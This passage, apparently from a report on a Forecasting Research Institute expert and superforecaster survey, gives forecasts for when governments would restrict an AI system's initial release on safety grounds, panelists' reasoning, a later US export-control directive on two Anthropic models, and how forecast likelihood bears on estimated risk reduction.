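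In Wave 9, FRI also asked the panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities already existed. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought governments would have less reason to act if companies held back dangerous models themselves. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

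On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the survey question's criteria, because the question was about initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch whether government action on GPT-5.6 and related models met the criteria.

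The likelihood of a restriction affects how much a government could gain by guaranteeing it, but doesn't measure how much safer the restriction would make people. Suppose a restriction would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in any scenario where it was in force. A forecaster who thinks the restriction is 50% likely has already counted half of that benefit in the baseline, so guaranteeing it would lower the estimate by only half a point.
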